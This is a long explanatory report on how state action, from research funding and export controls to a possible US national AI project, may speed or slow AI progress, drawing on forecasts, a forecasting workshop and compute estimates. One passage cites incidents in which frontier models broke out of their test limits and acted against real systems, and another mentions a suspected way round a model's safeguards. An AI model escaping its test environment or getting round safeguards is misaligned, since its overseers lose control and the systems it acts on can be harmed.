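# Government involvement in AI development and its effect on the expected pace of AI progress

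## How governments take part in AI development, and what sets its pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Private firms build most of these models in both the United States and China. Governments fund research, buy AI products, approve power lines, ban some sales and sometimes demand a say in what a company releases. People disagree about how this involvement affects the pace of AI progress, meaning how fast the abilities of the best models improve. A state can provide money, land and electricity that a company would struggle to get alone, but it can also forbid or delay companies' work.

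The pace of AI progress is different from the pace of adoption. Medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years of approvals, integration and training before hospitals use it widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves older regulations and contracts unaltered, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. "SI" in a federal document from late 2026 therefore covers ordinary AI systems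 too, although "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### Five kinds of state action

Most of what states do to AI development falls into five groups:

1. Paying for research and computing. The US Genesis Mission, which dates from November 2025, joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to science, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.
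2. Buying AI. The federal portal America.gov runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.
3. Easing access to power, land and permits. A presidential order of July 2025 sped up federal permits for data centres.
4. Restricting chips, models or releases. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a suspected way round its safeguards, an episode that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.
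5. Directing or owning developers. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which is the nearest American case so far, though Intel makes chips and does not build frontier models.

Some programmes fit more than one group. The Genesis Mission counts as paying for research, but its stated purpose is to use AI on scientific problems, and funding the use of AI advances the frontier less than funding improvements to AI.

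### Total and soft nationalisation

The fifth group ranges from a seat on an advisory committee to outright seizure. In total nationalisation, the traditional sense of the word, the state takes full ownership and control of a private company or industry. In soft nationalisation, the government gains control without ownership, building it up through rules, contracts and rights of access. Each of these measures can be milder or harsher. A government might start by asking companies to report large training runs, then place inspectors inside the companies, and finally require its approval before each run begins. Its role in management can range from providing advisers to appointing executives.

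There are decent reasons to expect the United States government to involve itself in AI development without taking over the companies. Several of the parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of the business, so a takeover would be extremely expensive and would be challenged in court. It would also remove the competition that American policymakers credit for the country's lead. A government that mainly wants military access to the technology and to deny it to rivals can do both without owning the companies.

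The objection is that these obstacles apply only in ordinary times. A government that came to see advanced AI as decisive for national survival would probably find the money and the legal authority, and soft control might then closely resemble total control. So the disagreement is largely about how alarmed governments will become, and how quickly.

An essay in the Cairo Review describes a likely American path in which the government first gains visibility into what companies are training, then grants conditional permission for some training and releases, and then integrates companies into classified and defence work. It would seize companies only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. The essay calls the Chinese equivalent "state steering". Beijing has less need to seize companies because it can already shape them through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing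 power, and a seized laboratory might lose the researchers who made it valuable. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, which has a quite different motive, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

A national project, in which a government decides whether to train an advanced AI system and acquires the result, goes further than all of these. Forecasters have estimated the probability of such a project.

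### What goes into progress

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Analysts count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and often express a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026) that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Companies split their compute between training new models, running experiments to find better methods, and inference, which means running finished models.

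Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers find such improvements by running experiments, which also require computation, and they increasingly use AI systems to help with the work.

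Data and electricity limit how quickly AI training can grow. The public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of high-quality text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training sets already approach that size. Images, video and AI-generated examples can add to the supply. AI-generated examples are most dependable in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. On current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and the same report expects American construction to support runs of around 10. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a permit that a government grants today does little to speed up AI development over the next year.

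Relieving one shortage helps only until another becomes the limit. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute can keep growing only if investment, data, hardware and energy grow with it.

A simple identity ties several of these inputs together:

effective training compute = spending on the training run × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give the raw number of operations. The third adjusts for better methods. If a new technique halves the computation that a given result requires, each operation counts double. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, uses the same factors. As an example of computation per dollar, it uses an H100, which costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations in a year, or about 10¹⁸ per dollar of the purchase price. Power, cooling and networking add to the cost of a large installation.

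Recent growth in training compute has come more from higher spending than from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the group measures. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) instead divides fivefold compute growth by a hardware gain of 1.4 to get investment growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Spending is also the factor that a government can most directly increase.

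Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. *Meek Models* uses 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about threefold but does not rule out anything from two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold by comparing the scores of some 200 models with the compute behind them. If raw compute grows fivefold a year, a range of two to six means that effective compute grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year. This uncertainty makes it hard to isolate how much a government added.

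| State action | Factor it touches | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for research and computing | Spending; algorithmic efficiency, if researchers publish or share their methods | Up |
| Buying AI | Spending, through company revenue and investor confidence | Up, after a delay |
| Easing power, land and permits | Spending, by letting companies put money to work sooner; computation per dollar, if power and construction get cheaper | Up |
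| Restricting chips | Computation per dollar, and the amount a buyer can spend usefully | Down for the targeted country |
| Restricting models or releases | Spending, through lost revenue; algorithmic efficiency, if the rules also limit the sharing of research | Down, often slightly |
| Directing or owning developers | All three | Up if the state pools money and chips well; down if researchers leave or decisions slow |

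The factors also affect each other. In *GATE*, each unit of computing capacity costs more the faster the world tries to add it, because chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand quickly. A sudden increase in public funding would therefore raise the first factor but lower the second, and some of the subsidy would go toward higher chip prices. The factors also take effect at different times, since a better algorithm gets more out of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only once someone buys the new chips.

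### From more compute to an earlier date

A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI reaches a stated level of ability. The level that people argue about most is AGI, artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. To turn a faster input into an earlier date, one compares the gain with the growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, and a government programme makes four times as much available from 2028 onwards. The amount of compute expected in 2030 then arrives in 2029, and every later amount also comes a year early. In general:

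years gained = log(one-off gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a doubling equals half a year of growth and a tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years. When growth is slower, the same gain equals more time. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for quarterly sales of AI computing power, a fourfold gain would equal a year and a half of growth.

This arithmetic holds only if the gain lasts. If a government buys chips this year that companies would have bought next year, compute soon returns to its previous path and reaches later levels no sooner. The arithmetic also covers only raw compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of what the government does, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the fourfold gain brings its later levels forward by less than seven months. Those levels would arrive a full year earlier only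 if the extra chips also sped up the search for better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so the two rise and fall together. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that an AI system completes at a set rate of success. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, which slow down after about 2028, they find that AI able to finish month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The evidence that ability tracks compute this closely comes from only two families of models, and they do not consider it decisive. Their dates are also based on an older trend in which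 the time horizon doubled every seven months, while more recent estimates range from four to seven months. A more robust conclusion is that a lasting change in how fast compute grows moves distant milestones far more than a one-time increase in compute does.

Ability does not necessarily rise in proportion to compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by a steady 14 points a year while training compute has grown fivefold each year, so equal gains on the index have required ever larger increases in compute. Time horizon, however, has grown exponentially along with compute. Whether a fourfold gain looks large or small therefore depends on the measure, and a gain on either measure does not guarantee that a model is useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, for example, even though it had improved about as much as the scaling trends predicted.

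Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could create a feedback loop that makes the conversion unreliable. If the loop became strong enough, progress would accelerate without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each point on the Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated cases, with the disputed rate of algorithmic efficiency as the largest source of uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues assume the loop does not occur. If it did, a modest early push from a government could shift later dates by more than the formula allows, although a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold back the acceleration.

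### Three effects that people run together

"Speeding up AI" can mean improving the best model anyone has (the world frontier), improving one country's position relative to others, or releasing models to the public sooner. A single policy can advance one of these goals while setting back another.

A government policy can change a country's standing in AI without advancing the world frontier. Chip restrictions on a rival are the clearest example, since they may weaken the rival's position without changing the frontier if the leading companies are elsewhere. Subsidizing a laboratory that trails the leaders likewise improves its country's standing without giving the world any new AI capability. Faster permits in the country where the leading companies build could both improve that country's standing and advance the frontier.

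Release controls apply after a model has been trained. Anthropic had already trained Fable 5 and judged it ready when the US government restricted access to it, so the restriction changed who could use the model but not its abilities. A company can also keep using a withheld model to develop the next one. Over the longer run, however, lost sales leave less to spend on training, and The Cairo Review warns that discretionary intervention by Washington makes open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers. Release controls could therefore change which country leads in AI.

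For all three, the relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without government involvement. If a company would have built a data centre anyway, a grant towards the cost changes none of them. If the grant opens the site six months sooner, its effect is a gain of roughly six months at most.

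## What forecasters expect of governments, and whether it moved their dates

The idea that rivalry between governments could bring AGI sooner predates ChatGPT. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth expected machine learning to unsettle relations between countries. He thought it would create enormous businesses in some places and destroy jobs in others, make new weapons possible, and eventually speed up science, so that the leading country might be the first to get, say, working fusion power. He expected governments to respond by investing money and protecting their own companies, starting an arms race that would speed up research and bring AGI sooner.

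The largest technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, according to a McKinsey estimate that Hogarth cites, while the US government spent $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research. Hogarth thought total investment could grow 10-fold to 100-fold if states came to see AI as they had once seen the atomic bomb. He did not expect progress to grow in proportion, and he acknowledged that more funding does not always produce more progress.

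Much of this looks right eight years later. States do treat AI as a strategic technology, and investment has grown enormously. But most of the money came from companies, rather than from the frightened governments Hogarth expected to supply it. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in the Colossus 2 data centre alone would cost about $45 billion. Newer chips give the same computing power for less, but even half that sum is about what the big technology companies spent on AI in all of 2016. It is hard to confirm that rivalry between states sped up research, because companies might have spent just as much if the United States and China had got along.

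Hogarth also listed nine things a government can do to advance its interests in AI, from research grants, which were common, to nationalising companies, which was rare. He expected governments to use the more drastic measures more often. The US government's stake in Intel fits that prediction. But the United States has since also banned the sale of chips to a rival and ordered a domestic company to withhold a model, and neither measure is on his list. He also predicted that the US government would bring no antitrust action against Google and Amazon, because it would want them strong against China. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. Governments have goals besides winning a race, and some of those goals slow companies down.

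### Two scenarios with a government role

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have a government AGI project under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, to follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

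He thought the government would add three main things: trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power, a merger of the leading laboratories, and security that no start-up could provide. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The government would not necessarily nationalise the companies. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagined companies joining more or less voluntarily.

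Aschenbrenner argues for the project mostly for reasons other than speed. He worried that China would steal the weights of the best models (the numbers that make up a trained model), that chief executives would command something like a private nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would rush past safety problems. A merged project with a clear lead could delay a training run by a few months to check that the next model was safe. In his account, the state therefore both speeds up and slows down progress, and he does not estimate the net effect. He also gives no separate date for a world in which the government stays out, because he considers its involvement inevitable. But he thinks the government might notice only in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which implies that the explosion could start without government involvement.

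By December 2026, the period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast had only just begun. The leading American companies were still separate and competing, and Congress had not appropriated trillions for a merged project. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change opinion in Washington. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts several incidents in July and August 2026 that came close to this, in which frontier models broke out of the limits of their tests and acted against real systems. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These steps fall far short of a Manhattan Project, but Aschenbrenner did predict a late and clumsy response. He pointed out that American officials ignored a British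 report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb for months in 1941 before they started building one.

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a similar story month by month about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI efforts and prioritizes buying compute. By 2027 the US government has a close partnership with OpenBrain and controls its most important decisions on training and release. The story then splits into two endings. The company and the government race on in one and slow down in the other, where the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to give OpenBrain most of the trailing companies' computing power.

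In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. A story with that much detail is bound to be wrong somewhere, but the overall timeline was close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered the median outcome when they began writing.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the project's own scenario. The scenario's predictions about governments were less accurate. The project had seen no sign that Beijing had merged the Chinese projects or begun to prioritise compute to the degree it had imagined. The project's other guesses about China were closer. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and a comparison on Epoch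 AI's Capabilities Index gives a gap of about four months.

AI advanced almost on schedule without state involvement, but this doesn't show that the state hardly matters. The merger in the scenario mainly helps China catch up, so its absence would have little effect on the world frontier, and the closer American partnership comes only in 2027.

### The odds of a US-led project

Aschenbrenner called government control inevitable but gave no probability. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) tried to estimate one in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

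The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each participant makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates and reasons, discusses them, and estimates again. Nobody has to agree, and the organisers average the final answers.

The milestone was AIR-10, an AI system that makes the algorithmic research of leading AI teams ten times faster. Faster hardware research or faster engineering of large training runs does not count. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and other teams one week with the system. Judges who did not know which teams had used the system would compare the results.

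Participants estimated the probability that a US-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. Only a full national project counts, meaning that the government controls when development starts and stops and also acquires the finished model.

This definition is strict. If a president receives daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, but lets the company finish and release the model, the project is not US-led. A law requiring companies to hand over copies of militarily important models would not create a US-led project either. The 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 also do not meet the definition, because Anthropic itself had decided to train the model.

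The average estimate was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also estimated the probability of each form that such a project could take:

| Form | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
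| Government laboratory | One government laboratory runs the project from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

Four participants favoured the consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. A consortium might also need little money from Congress, since the companies already have the chips and staff. The consortium's lead is partly due to its definition, which includes any combination of two laboratories. Government laboratories ranked low because they are far behind the companies in computing power and talent. Several people thought nationalisation was politically unrealistic, and two thought the government would be more likely to seize a company after seeing an impressive finished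 model than halfway through training. Five said legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a US-led project, if there were one. The main argument for expecting military control was that national security would probably be the reason for the project.

The participants were very unsure of their forecasts. Each gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideally rational and well-informed forecaster, and the average range for the main question was 11–61%. Discussion did not narrow the ranges, which were on average 48.9 percentage points wide at the start and 50.1 at the end. Participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their last ones (an R² of 0.9). The R² could be that high even if everyone had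 raised their estimates substantially. Eight of the eleven did raise theirs after seeing a table of how often the US government had led past innovations, but the changes were small. The two participants with the lowest final estimates became less certain, and one of them widened their range from 2–16% to 0–35%.

When Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote their report, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI" much lower, at 13%. That is a different milestone, and the Metaculus question did not require it to arrive in the United States by 2035. However, AI that transforms the world probably comes later than AI that speeds up research, which should give governments more time to get involved, so the difference in definitions does not obviously explain the lower figure. The Metaculus forecasters may have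 been more sceptical of governments than the people who accepted an invitation to a workshop about them.

Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, so I would take the 34% to mean only that a US-led project is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

Four workshop participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to plan and launch a project. By this argument, short timelines make a US-led project less likely. The workshop did not address whether a project would make AIR-10 arrive sooner, because participants took arrival by 2035 as given.

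### Two surveys, more than a decade apart

For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts, the kind of people who might have to run or oversee such a project. Of these respondents, who answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% had worked for the US government. Their median best guess for "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident of such systems by 2040. The median best guess for "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass people in all domains, was 2038, although twenty respondents said that the transition to ASI would never happen.

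The organisers recruited respondents through professional networks and personal suggestions, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI important. Respondents agreed almost unanimously that their own sector, national security, underestimates the pace of AI and adapts slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Several preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" model, which they feared would deepen the government's dependence on a few firms. These comments suggest that respondents did not see the state as the main driver of AI progress.

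A panel that answered at almost the same time gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute collected the answers in April and May and published them in June.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. The panel counts an AI as AGI only if it is commercially available, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI could reach human-level intelligence in the practitioners' sense years before it met all of these conditions. The panel's medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert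 thought 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that a median represents suggests roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts were even more cautious than the headline date implies.

The panel may have been too cautious. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the panel underestimated progress over the next eight months, it may also have underestimated progress over the next twenty years, though the first error doesn't guarantee the second.

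### Why forecasters changed their dates in 2026

Forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later over these years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of public forecasters, only one of whom moved a date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who changed a date moved it earlier. The paper names these periods after AI companies, with 2026 as the "Anthropic era", rather than after any law or government programme.

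The AI Futures Project gives unusually detailed reasons. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because of newer measurements of the tasks AI can complete. By the next update the authors preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

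time needed = 5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of spring 2028, counting from mid-2026. The formula has no term for governments, but a government could still change that date by changing how fast uplift doubles, for example by limiting training compute.

According to Tkeshelashvili, many of the national security practitioners had also revised their predictions in the preceding months. Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed just before the first of the summer's security incidents. Several respondents wrote that capabilities were arriving faster than they had expected.

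In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also brought his forecast forward. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He announced the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay based largely on how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

All of these people changed their dates because of what AI systems could do, but governments may still have influenced the dates indirectly. If faster permits let a company open a data centre early, and the company used it to train a better model, a forecaster would see only the better model. Export controls could likewise have held back Chinese models without appearing in forecasters' stated reasons. A trend in AI ability already includes the effects of past government action, and a forecaster who extrapolates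 it implicitly assumes that governments will keep doing about the same.

### Dates that depend on what governments do

To measure the effect of state involvement, one would want the same forecaster to give two dates, one with the involvement and one without. Most of the forecasts above offer a single date, and they differ in what they assume about governments:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Assumption about governments |
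|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | By 2030 | A US project starts by 2028 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AGI-like systems | 2032 (median) | Left to each respondent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, under a demanding definition | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Left to each respondent |
| AI Futures Project, from mid-2026 | Automated Coder and later milestones | Varies by author | No government slowdown |

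The AI Futures Project recently clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. Readers who expect governments to slow AI would therefore need to add their own estimate of the delay to the project's dates. The clarification also makes the new dates harder to compare with the old ones, because part of any difference may come from the change in assumptions.

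The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) comes closest to giving separate dates with and without government action. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments act decisively, and would arrive in 2030 if they did not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. The US government agrees to it after several alarming advances in AI, because it concludes that it cannot control the situation while the race continues.

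The ten-year delay is very large, but it comes from a plan the authors recommend, not from a prediction of what governments will achieve. Under the plan, the two governments deliberately hold superintelligence back until 2040. The two dates show how much delay the authors consider worth aiming for and plausible under an ambitious agreement. They don't cover the milder measures that governments have actually taken, or any government efforts to speed AI up. Hogarth and Aschenbrenner both thought governments could speed AI up, but neither estimated by how many months or years.

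Forecasters have made conditional forecasts about causes other than government action. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey about AI systems automating AI research, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Whitfill and colleagues' dates depend on the growth of compute, so one could use their model to estimate a policy's effect after working out how much compute the policy adds or removes. The AI Futures Project has taken a step in this direction by explicitly simulating the leading company's training runs, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute.

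Asking forecasters for a date "if there is a national project" would not be enough, because of the timing problem that came up in the AIR-10 workshop. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and the government manages to start a project in 20% of the early cases and 50% of the late ones. Even if the project has no effect on the date, the average arrival date is about 2032 in the cases with a project and about 2030 in the cases without one. The project would appear to delay AGI by two years, only because a later arrival gives the government more time to start one. The bias could also go the other way, if rapid progress frightened a government into acting.

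A better question would hold the state of AI on the day of the decision constant across the government's options. For example, forecasters could suppose that the US government has to decide in January 2028 whether to merge the leading laboratories, and then give one AGI date for each choice. Without such answers, we cannot tell from the forecasts here whether government involvement has brought AGI closer or pushed it back, let alone by how many months. We also cannot tell whether the practitioners expect AGI so much sooner than the expert panel because they expect more from governments, since neither survey included a question about how respondents' expectations of governments affected their dates.

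## Calculations of how much a national project could speed up computing

Analysts have estimated how much compute, one input to AI progress, a government could add. They can base such estimates on the market prices of chips and compare them with the budgets of past state programmes.

Most of these calculations respond to a November 2024 proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members of the Commission voted for the report. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a higher bar than matching people across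 nearly all mental work.

The Commission asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that decides whose orders American suppliers must fill first. The Obsolete Newsletter criticised it for calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The Commission named no budget or completion date, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a scale of spending, and forecasters had been using that comparison for years.

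### A state-sized budget in an older forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation the training would need by comparing it with biological processes. In Epoch AI's summary, the typical estimates range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on the whole evolution of nervous systems. She then projected when a developer could pay for that much computation, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and a growing willingness to spend.

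Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2040, doubling about every two years. Cotra based the 2040 figure on the finances of the largest technology companies, which each held $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash and were worth roughly ten times that. A company could perhaps borrow 10–50% of its value for a promising enough project. It could then fund a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and the final training run might account for between a tenth and a half of that cost.

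Cotra used the costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo to set a maximum of about 1% of the largest country's GDP for spending on compute in a single training run. In the passage quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the cap as up to 1% of GDP for up to five years, which would allow up to five times as much spending, but Cotra's wording refers to one run.

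Cotra's timeline, with its median of 2050 (later revised to 2040), already assumes that someone will eventually spend as much as a government would in a national emergency. Subtracting a few years from her dates for a Manhattan Project therefore risks counting some of the money twice. A project in the 2020s could still bring the dates forward in her model, because ordinary spending does not reach that level until the 2040s.

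The spending assumption matters a great deal. Hadshar replaced several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2022, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest reason was that the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure companies had passed by 2023.

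### Three years of an Apollo-sized budget

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what a national project could do by the end of 2027, without predicting or recommending one. They assumed that the US government starts the project, pools the private sector's chips, and raises investment in compute to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or NASA's Apollo-era budget took at its peak. That share was 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and 0.8% for NASA, equivalent to about $244 billion.

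Their main estimate uses the larger budget for three years. The first step is to work out the combined speed of the chips:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The terms in brackets represent the three years of purchases, and each year's chips give 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the previous year's. The final factor is roughly how much computing an H100 gave per dollar in 2025.

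A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.4 accounts for utilisation, since chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and achieve perhaps 40% of their rated speed. The 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but twice as fast to process.

For a second estimate, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI chips. This gave average US hardware spending of about $230 billion a year and a total of about 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimated that these chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and number format of the first estimate, however, 27 million chips give only about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. A run of that size would use nearly 10,000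 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The second estimate is based on the chips companies were already on course to buy, and its total is about the same as an Apollo-sized budget would provide. The project therefore gets ahead mainly by using nearly all of the country's AI chips for one training run, and it needs few chips beyond those companies were going to buy.

### Power for 27 million chips

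Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. They assumed the hardest case, in which all the power has to reach one place. Power companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to move the project's orders to the front of the queue or requisition existing plants. They concluded that chips would run short before electricity did.

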